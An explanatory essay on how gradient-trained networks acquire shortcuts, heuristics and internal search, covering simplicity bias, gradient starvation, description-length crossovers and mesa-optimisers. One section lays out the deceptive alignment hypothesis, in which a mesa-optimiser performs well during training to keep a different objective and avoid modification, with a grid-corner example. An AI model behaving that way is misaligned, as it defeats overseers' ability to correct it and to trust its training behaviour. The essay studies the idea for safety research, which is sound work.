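# Learned optimisers and learned heuristics: how gradient-trained systems come to use strategies their designers did not program

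## What training fixes and what it leaves open

Learned heuristics and learned optimisers are strategies that a neural network can acquire in training and that no programmer wrote. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input (an image, a sentence, a board position) into an output (a label, the next word, a move). What it computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the function's layout and write the training procedure, which sets the weights and, with them, the network's strategy for getting from input to output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

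Two strategies can give the same answers throughout training and different answers afterwards. To predict what a trained system will do in a new situation, we have to find out which strategy it uses, and we often can't tell from the training record alone.

### One step of gradient descent

The standard procedure for setting weights is gradient descent. It starts from random weights and a training objective, which is a number that the procedure tries to improve. In the simplest case the number is a loss. The network produces an output for each training input, a formula compares that output with the right answer, and the loss is large when the two are far apart. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A single step is then

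new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

If the gradient's entry for a weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Training repeats this step many thousands of times on new batches of examples.

Some tasks, such as playing a game or carrying out a long chain of actions, come without correct answers to train on. Engineers instead supply a reward, a number that scores what happened, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more probable. This kind of training maximises a reward instead of minimising an error, and it estimates the gradient from sampled attempts, but the principle is the same.

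The gradient depends on how wrong each output on the training inputs was and how much that output would change if a given weight changed. Engineers often add a mild penalty on large weights, which is about the only other term in common use. Neither the error nor the penalty specifies how the network should compute its outputs. So two networks that give the same outputs on every training input have the same loss on the data, even if they compute those outputs differently and give very different answers on other inputs.

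### Two features that agree

Suppose a network has to label pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Each picture has two yes/no features: whether the bird has a waterbird's shape, and whether the background is water. The correct label depends on the shape. Suppose also that the training distribution, the range and frequency of inputs in training, contains only waterbird shapes on water and landbird shapes on other backgrounds.

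| Shape | Background | In training? | Answer by "use shape" | Answer by "use background" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | water | yes | right | right |
| landbird | land | yes | right | right |
| waterbird | land | no | right | wrong |
| landbird | water | no | right | wrong |

Both rules score 100% in training. On the other two combinations of shape and background, which are out of distribution, the shape rule scores 100% and the background rule scores 0%. A larger training set of the same kind would not distinguish the two rules, and neither would a test set drawn from it.

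Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small three-layer network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the objects changed position, because it had learned to classify them by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have learned to use location, because it applies the same detectors at every position in an image. A network's architecture can therefore rule out some of the strategies that the training data allow.

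### When 5% of the cases conflict

If 5% of the training pictures show a bird on the wrong background, the background rule scores 95% and the shape rule still scores 100%, so the training objective now distinguishes them. A two-weight model shows where this training signal comes from.

Each feature is either +1 (waterbird, water) or −1 (landbird, land), and the network's score is u × shape + v × background, where a positive score means "waterbird". The margin is the score with its sign set so that positive means the network is right. It equals u + v when shape and background match, and u − v when they conflict. Under the usual logistic loss, each picture pushes on the weights with strength 1/(1 + e^margin), which is one half when the network is undecided, close to zero when it is confidently right, and close to one when it is confidently wrong.

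Pictures in which shape and background agree push u, the weight on shape, and v, the weight on background, up by the same amount. If all pictures agree, the two weights always receive identical updates, so any initial difference between them remains. Conflicting pictures push u up and v down. With both weights at zero and 5% conflict, the total push on shape is 0.95 × ½ + 0.05 × ½ = 0.50, and on background 0.95 × ½ − 0.05 × ½ = 0.45. This small difference is present from the first step and comes entirely from the 5% of pictures that conflict.

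Suppose instead that the background weight v has grown faster, perhaps because water is easier to detect than the outline of a bird. When v reaches about 2.94 and the shape weight u is still zero, each agreeing picture pushes with strength 0.05 and each conflicting picture with strength 0.95. The pushes on v cancel, and those on u add up to 0.095, half of it from the few pictures that the background rule gets wrong. The shape weight still receives a signal, but at less than a fifth of its original strength.

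In this small example, shape eventually catches up. Real networks have to build their features, which can change the outcome. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two parts of the input differ, so neither part is useful alone. A third part matches the label in most cases by itself. The network learns the third part first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies nearly all the examples where that part matches the label correctly and with high confidence, so they contribute almost nothing to further training. The size of the easy feature also suppresses the growth of the hard one.

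They prove that if the share of conflicting cases shrinks quickly enough as the inputs get larger, accuracy tends to 100% on agreeing cases and 0% on conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the intended rule if the easy feature were absent. In one simulated run with 10% conflicting cases, the intended feature stayed suppressed. With larger shares, some of the network's units learned the intended feature after roughly 500 steps while others kept the easy one. The proof covers only the extreme case of a shrinking share. For a fixed share, they offer simulations and an idealised calculation for a single unit, whose easy feature settles at the same margin as in the two-weight model above, log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for 5% conflict. The results still suggest fairly clearly that, in the bird example, a gradient signal favouring the intended rule can exist but be too weak to install it, and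 that the outcome depends heavily on how hard each feature is to compute. Gradient training tends to find simple functions before complex ones, which is called simplicity bias.

The Waterbirds dataset is a photographic version of the bird example. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes it as birds cut out of one image collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another, with 95% of each type on its matching background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training on this set reached 60% accuracy on the minority pictures. A rule based only on background would score 0% on these pictures, and one based only on shape would score 100%, so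 the network was following neither. The 60% score could mean that the network blended the two features on every picture, or that it recognised some birds by shape and used the background for the rest.

### Heuristics, shortcuts, search and optimisers

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives good answers on common inputs without solving the general problem. A chess network that always takes the most valuable piece it can capture would be using one. That move is often good, but the rule doesn't account for what the opponent can do next.

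A shortcut is a heuristic that relies on a feature correlated with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a water background in pictures of waterbirds. Some definitions are narrower. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a shortcut must also be shorter to write down than the intended rule. Memorisation can qualify under that definition. If only two strings in a small training set satisfy the intended rule, a list of those two may be shorter than the rule, but it will reject every longer string that should pass.

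Internal search is computation inside the network that represents several possible courses of action and selects among them. A chess network would be searching if it represented two candidate moves and the likely reply to each, then chose a move by comparing them. These representations would have to be in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained network that itself runs an optimisation process when someone uses it. For example, a network might receive five pairs of numbers and a sixth number without its partner. It could start with a straight line, adjust the slope and height until the line fits the five pairs, and then read the missing number off the line. The network's weights would stay fixed while it did this, and the line and its adjustments would exist only in the activations.

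Real networks can combine heuristics and search. A game-playing network might use a rule of thumb to pick a few promising moves and then search among them. On familiar positions, it could play exactly the same moves as a network that never searches.

### Update rules that engineers train on purpose

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "learned optimizer" in a different sense, to mean a network that engineers train to replace the hand-written part of the gradient step. "Trained update rule" is a less confusing name. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) presents a current example, a tiny two-layer network with eight units per layer. For each weight, the network takes in statistics about recent gradients and returns the direction the weight should move. Hand-written code then rescales the result, and the user still chooses the step size.

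The team trained Celo2, a learned optimiser, for 4.5 hours of GPU time on four image-classification tasks using 8-by-8-pixel images, adjusting it to lower the average loss of the small networks it trained. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger. Celo2 remained stable and did at least as well as AdamW, a standard hand-written optimiser. VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser, took 4,000 months of time on Google's TPU chips to train and did not generalise to models beyond about 600 million weights.

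Engineers trained Celo2 to be an optimiser. They call its rule at every step and can replace it with AdamW at any time. A mesa-optimiser would arise inside a network that engineers trained for some other job, and they might not know it was there. In both cases the rule comes from training, so engineers have to test how it behaves far from the training tasks, and VeLO shows that the results can be disappointing.

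### Four ways of looking inside

When outputs leave several strategies standing, researchers turn to the activations. Four methods do most of the work.

A probe is a small model, often a simple linear formula, that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. They run the network on labelled inputs, record the activations at one layer and fit the probe to predict the labels from them. High accuracy means the information is present in a readable form. As a check, they can fit a second probe to random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first result shows little more than the probe's flexibility.

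Ablation means removing a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measuring how the output changes. A large drop in performance is evidence that the network relied on the component. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, since another component may carry the same information.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. For example, a researcher can take two pictures that differ only in their background, record a component's activations on the first, and insert them while the network processes the second. If the network's answer changes, that component carries information about the background that the network uses.

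Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. A common method is to average the activations on two sets of inputs, such as requests the model refuses and requests it accepts, subtract the second average from the first, and add a multiple of the difference. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering shows only that the direction can influence behaviour, because adding it may disturb several features at once or work through a route the network does not normally use.

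Probes are seriously limited because, unlike the other three, they do not intervene on anything. Activations hold much information that never reaches the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists grammatical structure, factual associations and truthfulness among the things that probes have recovered from language models. Some of this information may be left over from earlier stages of the computation. In the bird example, a probe might accurately read the background from a network that classifies only by shape. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property it is supposed to measure, and a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the property on its own.

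Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the information a probe can read from one language model's activations is also what determines the model's answers. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive while judging factual statements as true or false, and used a probe that reads from its activations whether a statement is true. They then split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

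Ablating features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. On held-out data the gap was much narrower, at 12.2% for features on both lists and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features also affected the model's answers. The result covers one model on one task, but it supports using a probe to choose where to intervene and the intervention to determine whether the network uses what the probe found.

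Identifying a strategy therefore takes several steps, and their order matters. An investigator first decides what would count as a heuristic, a search or an optimiser in the system, because otherwise no result can count for or against it. The investigator then estimates which strategy the data, the layout and the objective favour. Tests on inputs where the candidate strategies would produce different outputs eliminate some of them with little effort, and the investigator inspects the mechanism to distinguish those that remain. Finally, the investigator predicts how the network will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. The prediction applies to the particular network under study, since the same recipe run from another random starting point, or seed, can produce a network that behaves differently.

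## What counts as a learned optimiser, and when training should produce one

To test whether a network contains an optimiser, we need a definition that some networks would fail. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) proposed one that later writers have both used and disputed. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents.

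A system counts as an optimiser only if it runs a search itself, however good its results are. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimises most image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers themselves just turn a picture into a label. *Risks from Learned Optimization* coined the word "mesa-optimiser" for a learned optimiser, meaning the whole network rather than a smaller agent inside it.

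When training produces a mesa-optimiser, there are two objectives. Engineers write the training objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective, and training uses it to select the network's weights. The mesa-objective is the one the network uses to choose its outputs. Nobody writes it, and it is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training.

Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and an agent that searches for routes to red things will earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a red object that isn't a door, the first agent will go to a door and the second to the red object. The bird problem in the previous section involved the same ambiguity, but in a label instead of a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the agent's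 objective match the base objective "inner alignment", and the task of making the base objective match what the engineers want "outer alignment".

### Selection, control and effects on the world

The 2019 definition leaves out many systems that steer the world effectively. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) separates two things that people call optimisation. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best. Gradient descent is an example, since only the final weights matter. A control process gets one attempt, and everything it does along the way counts. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it can't fly several paths and keep the best one.

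A missile that steers by a formula and never compares plans isn't an optimiser in the 2019 sense, even if it has a simple model of where its target is going. Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents at some point before they search, and that a powerful controller could be badly misaligned without any internal search. The distinction between selection and control isn't sharp. Natural selection is a selection process, yet it has no separate trial period in which failures have no consequences. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that a game-playing program needs both.

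*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by how the whole physical arrangement behaves, ignoring its internal structure. Such a system moves towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, and continues to do so when disturbed. A tree growing in a patch of soil qualifies, because it keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. A satellite doesn't, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A capped bottle of water doesn't either, because a water molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return.

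Flint's clearest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimises (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1, and at each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope, 4x(x² − 2). The slope at 1 is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates gradually climb to 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still converges to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. This program doesn't recover from every change, since a negative estimate would take it to −1.414.

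### A thermostat, a chess program and a table of moves

Three systems will serve as examples. A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. A chess program looks ahead at possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move that scores best. A lookup table lists a good move for each of many chess positions. Someone worked out those moves in advance by running the chess program.

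| System | Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Selection or control (Demski) | Returns to its target when disturbed (Flint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | control | yes, together with the room and heater |
| Chess program | yes | control at the board, selection inside | yes, together with the game |
| Lookup table | no | control | only if it covers enough positions |

The thermostat represents its target temperature explicitly, but it doesn't meet the 2019 definition because it has no set of candidate actions to search through. The lookup table fails for the same reason, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a model that learns a separate output for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser.

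Neither Demski nor Flint discusses a table of chess moves, so these two verdicts are inferences from the wording of their definitions. A table that covered every position would steer games towards wins just as well as the chess program that produced it, even if someone moved a piece during the game, so the two would count the same under Flint's definition. A table that covered only a few openings would have no move to play after the same disturbance. No real table could list every chess position, so in practice a game would eventually reach a position where the program could choose a move and the table could not.

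Flint also asks whether a system is retargetable, meaning that a tiny change can give it a new target. For the thermostat, turning the dial is enough. Reversing the sign of the chess program's scores would make it seek positions it used to avoid. Retargeting the lookup table would mean rewriting it entry by entry. The thermostat and the chess program are therefore both retargetable, although only the chess program searches.

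The 2019 definition is the most useful of the three for finding a network's strategy because it specifies internal parts that researchers can look for. It shouldn't be used to define what is dangerous, since a network that doesn't meet it can still pursue something unwanted very effectively.

### What search changes about prediction

Suppose a maze has three routes to the exit, which take 10, 14 and 20 steps. One network searches, and another has learned the rule "take the left-hand corridor", which happens to be the 10-step route. They behave identically in training. If someone blocks the left-hand corridor, the searching network can compare the remaining routes and take the one with 14 steps, even if no training maze required it. The network with the rule still takes the left-hand corridor and gets stuck at the barrier.

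A larger set of rules could cover the case where the left-hand corridor is closed. It would then match the searcher in this test too, and the two would differ only in situations the rules don't cover, such as a new 8-step route. Fixed rules can also handle a good deal of change if they use feedback. A thermostat keeps a room warm through an unusually cold week without any new actions. But if the heater breaks, the thermostat will keep switching it on, because it has no mechanism for finding another way to warm the room.

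As Demski points out, a search can only do as well as the model of the world it searches in. If the network's internal map omits the new barrier, it will choose the blocked route even after comparing the alternatives. And where the mesa-objective differs from the intended goal, the ability to find new actions makes the outcome worse. When the doors turn blue, the agent that searches for red things will find an efficient route to the wrong object instead of wandering about.

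So if investigators know that a network searches, they should expect it to stay competent in a wider range of conditions than a network of fixed rules would, and they should worry more about its objective. If the network follows fixed rules, it is more useful to ask which situations the rules cover.

### When training should favour a searcher

Hubinger and colleagues give theoretical reasons for expecting search in some networks and not in others. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so a network has no need to search. In chess, most positions are new to the network, so one that can search for a move during play has an advantage over one that relies on rules learned in training.

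They put this into a small model. Training can supply P bits of optimisation power, where each bit halves the set of strategies still under consideration. The network will meet N different situations, each of which requires a completely different strategy. Building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs uses up f(x) bits of training. The remaining bits go into rules, which training has to divide among the N situations. Each situation therefore benefits from

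(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training finds the x for which this is largest.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training to produce. With 10 situations, putting all of P into rules gives each situation 100 bits, while putting it all into search gives each 20. With 1,000 situations, rules give each situation only 1 bit, while search still gives 20. The two approaches are equal at 50 situations.

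Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifying assumptions. The most important is probably that the situations have nothing in common. In chess, a rule against leaving the queen undefended helps in a huge number of positions. If most useful rules apply this widely, the effective value of N is far below the number of positions, and the case for search is correspondingly weaker.

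Hubinger and colleagues also make a separate argument from compression. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training process with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might produce a general maze solver after training on only one maze. Simplicity bias favours this outcome, but they say it is unclear how far realistic training procedures select for optimisers. Compression also requires structure in the data, so it would not help a network that has to memorise random labels.

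Training a network to predict people might also encourage search, because people often choose actions by considering their consequences. A network that can represent this reasoning could reuse the same computation to choose its own actions.

Other conditions favour rules over search. Search takes computation each time the network runs, so a penalty on running time, or a limit on the number of steps between input and output, favours answers worked out during training. Memory relaxes the step limit by letting the network carry intermediate results from one step to the next. Programmers can also write the search themselves, as in the best Go and chess programs of 2019, which combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. This left less for a learned search to add. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search, but training won't necessarily produce it.

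Gradient descent must also be able to reach a search algorithm through small improvements, and a partly formed one may perform no better than none. A network could therefore keep using heuristics even though a complete search would score higher. This obstacle is particularly hard to assess in advance because it depends on whether the early pieces of a search are useful for something else.

A limit on running time can make learned search less likely, but it can also make any search that does arise more likely to have the wrong objective. This is because pursuing a simple stand-in for the base objective takes less computation than working out at run time what serves the base objective itself. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years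 later. A child who dislikes pain will avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since looked for it in networks that play Sokoban and chess and in models capable of in-context learning.

### The deceptive alignment hypothesis

Deceptive alignment is the hypothesis that a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective could perform well in training in order to keep that objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent whose objective is to reach corner B of a grid in as many of five episodes as possible. Training rewards reaching corner A and can change the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent goes straight to B, training replaces its objective and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three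 times. The hypothesis assumes that the network is a mesa-optimiser whose objective extends beyond the next weight update, that it can model what training selects for, and that it predicts the threat of modification will eventually end. Hubinger and colleagues describe their analysis as speculative.

One argument that training would produce a deceptive network relies on counting. Many objectives would give a network a reason to behave well until training ends, and far fewer amount to the intended goal, so a deceptive network seems the more likely result. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the inference. A count gives probabilities only if training is about equally likely to produce each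 possibility, and gradient descent is strongly biased towards some of them. The same reasoning would predict that networks nearly always fail on new test data, because far more functions fit only the training examples than also fit new data, yet networks routinely pass such tests. The objection seems right about the count, but it doesn't establish that gradient descent avoids deceptive objectives, which depends on what it is biased towards.

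### A test for internal search

If deceptive alignment is possible, good behaviour in training can't rule out a bad objective. Even without deception, a large enough set of rules can imitate a search. Researchers therefore need to test for a learned optimiser by intervening on the network's internal computation. They should check whether the network represents options or their outcomes, whether it compares them, and whether changing the representation changes its choice.

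In the maze with routes of 10, 14 and 20 steps, researchers might train probes to read the length of each route from the network's activations. They would then edit the activations without changing the maze. If the network compares lengths, raising the represented length of the shortest route from 10 to 12 should not change its choice, because 12 is still less than 14. Raising it to 16 should make the network switch to the 14-step route. If they also raise that route's represented length to 22, the network should return to the 10-step route, because 16 is now the lowest represented length. Random edits of the same size should not produce this pattern.

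The chess program would pass an equivalent test, since lowering the score of its preferred move below that of the runner-up changes what it plays. The thermostat would fail because, although changing its temperature reading changes what the heater does, nothing in it represents how warm the room would be if the heater stayed off. The lookup table would also fail, since editing an entry changes the move but the table contains no alternative moves to compare.

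Results from a real network will be harder to interpret. Researchers may find that it represents only the route it is about to take. If editing that representation redirects the network, that is evidence of a plan but not of a search. Failing to find representations of other routes would not rule out a search, because the probes may have missed them, or the network may store each one in several places so that editing one copy has no effect.

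An optimiser that improves a single candidate needs a different version of the test. The line-fitting network from the previous section holds one line at a time and adjusts it, as Flint's program does with its estimate of the square root. Editing the current line should have little effect on the final answer if enough steps remain for the network to correct it. Editing the network's representation of the data points should change the answer to the line that fits the edited points.

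## Estimating which strategy training will favour

Several strategies usually fit the training data, but simplicity bias makes some of them more likely to be learned than others. To predict which one training will favour, we need to know how simple each strategy is and how much less accurate a simple strategy can be and still be learned.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer both questions by treating training as a way of compressing the training labels. Suppose Ann and Ben both have the training pictures, but only Ann has the labels, and she wants to send them to Ben in as few bits as possible. She could send the labels one by one, or she could send a rule that predicts them from the pictures, plus the information Ben needs to correct its mistakes. A longer rule may need fewer corrections, but it shortens the whole message only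 if there are enough labels that the bits saved on corrections outnumber the bits added to the rule.

For a rule p, the cost to compare is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of excess bits per example. The theory says that training will produce the rule with the lowest total. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle.

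The bits in D come from the rule's probabilities. If a rule gives the correct label a probability of q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.15 bits at 90% and 0.014 bits at 99%. If the labels contain noise that no rule could predict, every rule needs some minimum number of bits to send them, so D includes only the bits above that minimum.

### A worked crossover

Suppose a network has to label birds and could learn any of three rules. The shortcut uses the background. The robust rule uses the bird's shape, which is occasionally too blurred to identify the bird. The third rule uses the shape and every cue to where the photographer was standing, so it also labels the blurred birds correctly, as long as the picture comes from a familiar site.

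| Rule | L (bits) | D (bits per example) | Total at 10,000 examples | Total at 200,000 | Total at 5,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1,000 | 0.20 | 3,000 | 41,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Robust rule | 9,000 | 0.04 | 9,400 | 17,000 | 209,000 |
| Every cue | 49,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49,000 | 49,000 |

The shortcut and the robust rule cost the same when

1,000 + 0.20N = 9,000 + 0.04N
0.16N = 8,000
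N = 50,000

The robust rule and the rule with every cue cost the same when

9,000 + 0.04N = 49,000
0.04N = 40,000
N = 1,000,000

So the shortcut wins below 50,000 examples, the robust rule from there to 1,000,000, and the rule that uses every cue above that. In general, the crossover between two rules is the difference in their description lengths divided by the difference in their excess bits. Making the shortcut less reliable therefore lowers the first crossover. If the shortcut's D rose to 0.36, that crossover would fall to 25,000 examples.

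The middle range can also vanish. At 240,000 examples, the shortcut and the rule with every cue both need 49,000 bits. The robust rule at that point needs 9,600 bits plus its own description, so if its description took more than 39,400 bits, it would never need the fewest bits. Training would go straight from one unreliable rule to the other, and no amount of data from the same distribution would produce the robust rule.

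### Predicting the switch in coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on a version of Colored MNIST, a set of tinted images of handwritten digits. The network has to tell whether a digit is below 5, and the intended feature is the digit's shape. The images come from two environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed.

In the first experiment, 75% of the images came from the same environment. Colour alone therefore gives the right answer 75% of the time, so encoding each label given the colour takes about 0.81 bits on average, while shape always gives the right answer. The formula predicts that models will rely on colour when the training set is small and on shape when it is large.

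The second experiment made shape the simpler but less accurate cue. The environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network that used shape perfectly could reach only 85% accuracy. Each image also had a watermark, a column of 32 pixels taken from a bank of 50 patterns for its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. This strategy is perfectly accurate on the training distribution but useless when the watermarks are unfamiliar.

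To compute the crossovers, the team needed a value of L for each rule. They made a training set in which they shuffled everything except the features the rule uses, and trained networks on larger and larger portions of it. At each size, they measured how much higher the network's loss was on the next block of labels than the fully trained network's, and added up the excess. Suppose the excess is 0.8 bits per label for the first 100 labels, 0.5 for the next 300, 0.2 for the next 600 and nothing after that. L is then 80 + 150 + 120 = 350 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

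They then trained ordinary networks on the full task at many dataset sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. Networks switched from one dominant feature to another near the predicted dataset size, and across all configurations the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. Adding noise to the colours made networks stop relying on colour at smaller dataset sizes, and enlarging the watermark bank made them keep relying on shape up to larger ones, as the formula implies.

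This is good evidence, although the forecast depends on training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The formula then predicts the result when the features compete, which the separate runs can't show. The experiments also used small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating L means training a new network from scratch for every point on the curve.

The formula predicts a sudden switch, but real networks switched gradually and used both features near the crossover. Marty and colleagues attribute the difference to their list of candidates, which contained only rules that each use a single feature. A rule that partly uses shape and falls back on colour might score better under the formula than either.

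In the watermark experiment, reliance on shape rose with the size of the training set, peaked, and then fell as the networks came to rely on watermarks instead. Past that peak, more data made the networks less robust. People often respond to a shortcut by collecting more examples of the same kind, but this result suggests first checking whether the intended rule is the most accurate one available on the training distribution. If some combination of incidental cues is more accurate, training on more data will eventually favour it.

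### How an easy feature starves a hard one

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss and never computes a description length, so we still need to explain why it would end up near the rule with the shortest description. Part of the reason is gradient starvation, in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a more general theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*.

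It works even when both features are always right. For example, a network's margin (positive when the network is right) might be 4u + v, where u is the weight on the easy feature and v is the weight on the hard one. The easy feature's signal is four times as strong.

1. Both weights start at zero, so the network is undecided and each example pushes with strength ½. The push is 4 × ½ = 2 on u and ½ on v.
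2. The weight on the easy feature grows four times as fast. When u reaches 1, v has reached 0.25.
3. The margin is now 4.25. The network is confidently right, and its loss is close to zero.
4. Each example now pushes with strength 1/(1 + e^4.25), or 0.014. The push on v has fallen from 0.5 to 0.014.

If the easy feature had been missing, the margin at v = 0.25 would have been only 0.25, and the push on v would have been 0.44, about thirty times stronger than with the easy feature present. The hard feature is still as informative as before, but the examples the model could have learned it from no longer produce errors.

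Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens under three main simplifications: the network is so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights, there are two classes, and the analysis covers two features that overlap slightly and differ in strength. The training objective must also penalise large weights.

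They also show that a small change in the data can cause this. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points whose best boundary was a curve. When they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes through a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, several standard regularisation methods, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

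A Colored MNIST experiment shows that a network can learn a shortcut without having to depend on it. In the two training environments, colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time, while shape matched it only 75% of the time because of 25% label noise. In the test, colour matched only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. Adding a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which stops the easy feature from driving the loss to zero, raised accuracy to 68.4%.

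The penalised network had still learned the colours. On blank images with only the colour left, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned the shapes and was less confident about colour, so it usually classified by shape when the two conflicted. The team chose the strength of the penalty using the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut couldn't do, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the penalty as a remedy.

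In this version of the task, colour is both the easier feature and the more accurate one in training. If colour and shape were the only two candidates, the description-length formula would favour colour at every dataset size. That forecast wouldn't depend on the order in which a network learns its features.

The problem also occurs in photographs. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures show blond men. With ordinary training, the network's average accuracy was 94.6%, but its accuracy on blond men, the worst group, was 40.4%. A variant of the output penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy to 91.6%.

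Gradient starvation can be useful when the easy feature remains reliable on new inputs, because blocking the weaker features may keep the network from fitting accidents of the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this may be why networks generalise so well when training and test data come from the same distribution.

### What the XOR theorem proves

A network that is nearly linear in its weights can't learn new features as it trains, and learning features is much of what real networks do. The theorem by LaBonte and Muthukumar doesn't assume near-linearity. It applies to a network trained on strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two values, so it depends on whether they differ. The third value is the shortcut, which fails to match the label in a fraction λ of cases, and the rest are noise. The network trains on a fresh batch of examples at every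 step.

According to the theorem, training favours the shortcut almost completely as d grows, provided that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d and the network's width, step size, batch size and starting weights stay within certain limits.

The proof shows that the shortcut becomes stronger than XOR before it slows XOR's growth. Early in training, the two features grow at similar percentage rates, but each step also adds a small fixed amount, which is smaller for XOR by a factor of around √d. With d = 10,000 input values, the shortcut therefore gets an early lead of about a hundredfold. It cuts off the growth of XOR only later, once the network has become confident on the matching cases.

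Only this later part of the proof needs λ to shrink. If λ stays fixed, the shortcut can grow past the point where the pushes from matching and conflicting cases cancel. Its weight then starts to fall, which weakens the suppression. For a single idealised unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long the XOR feature takes to catch up once the shortcut has settled:

time = log(√m / w) / (2λ(1 − λ)m), where m = log((1 − λ)/λ)

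Here w is the starting size of the XOR feature, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With w = 0.001, the result is about 27 for 5% conflicting cases and about 84 for 1%. The calculation leaves out most of what happens in a full network, so the ratio between the two results, roughly three, is more useful than either number.

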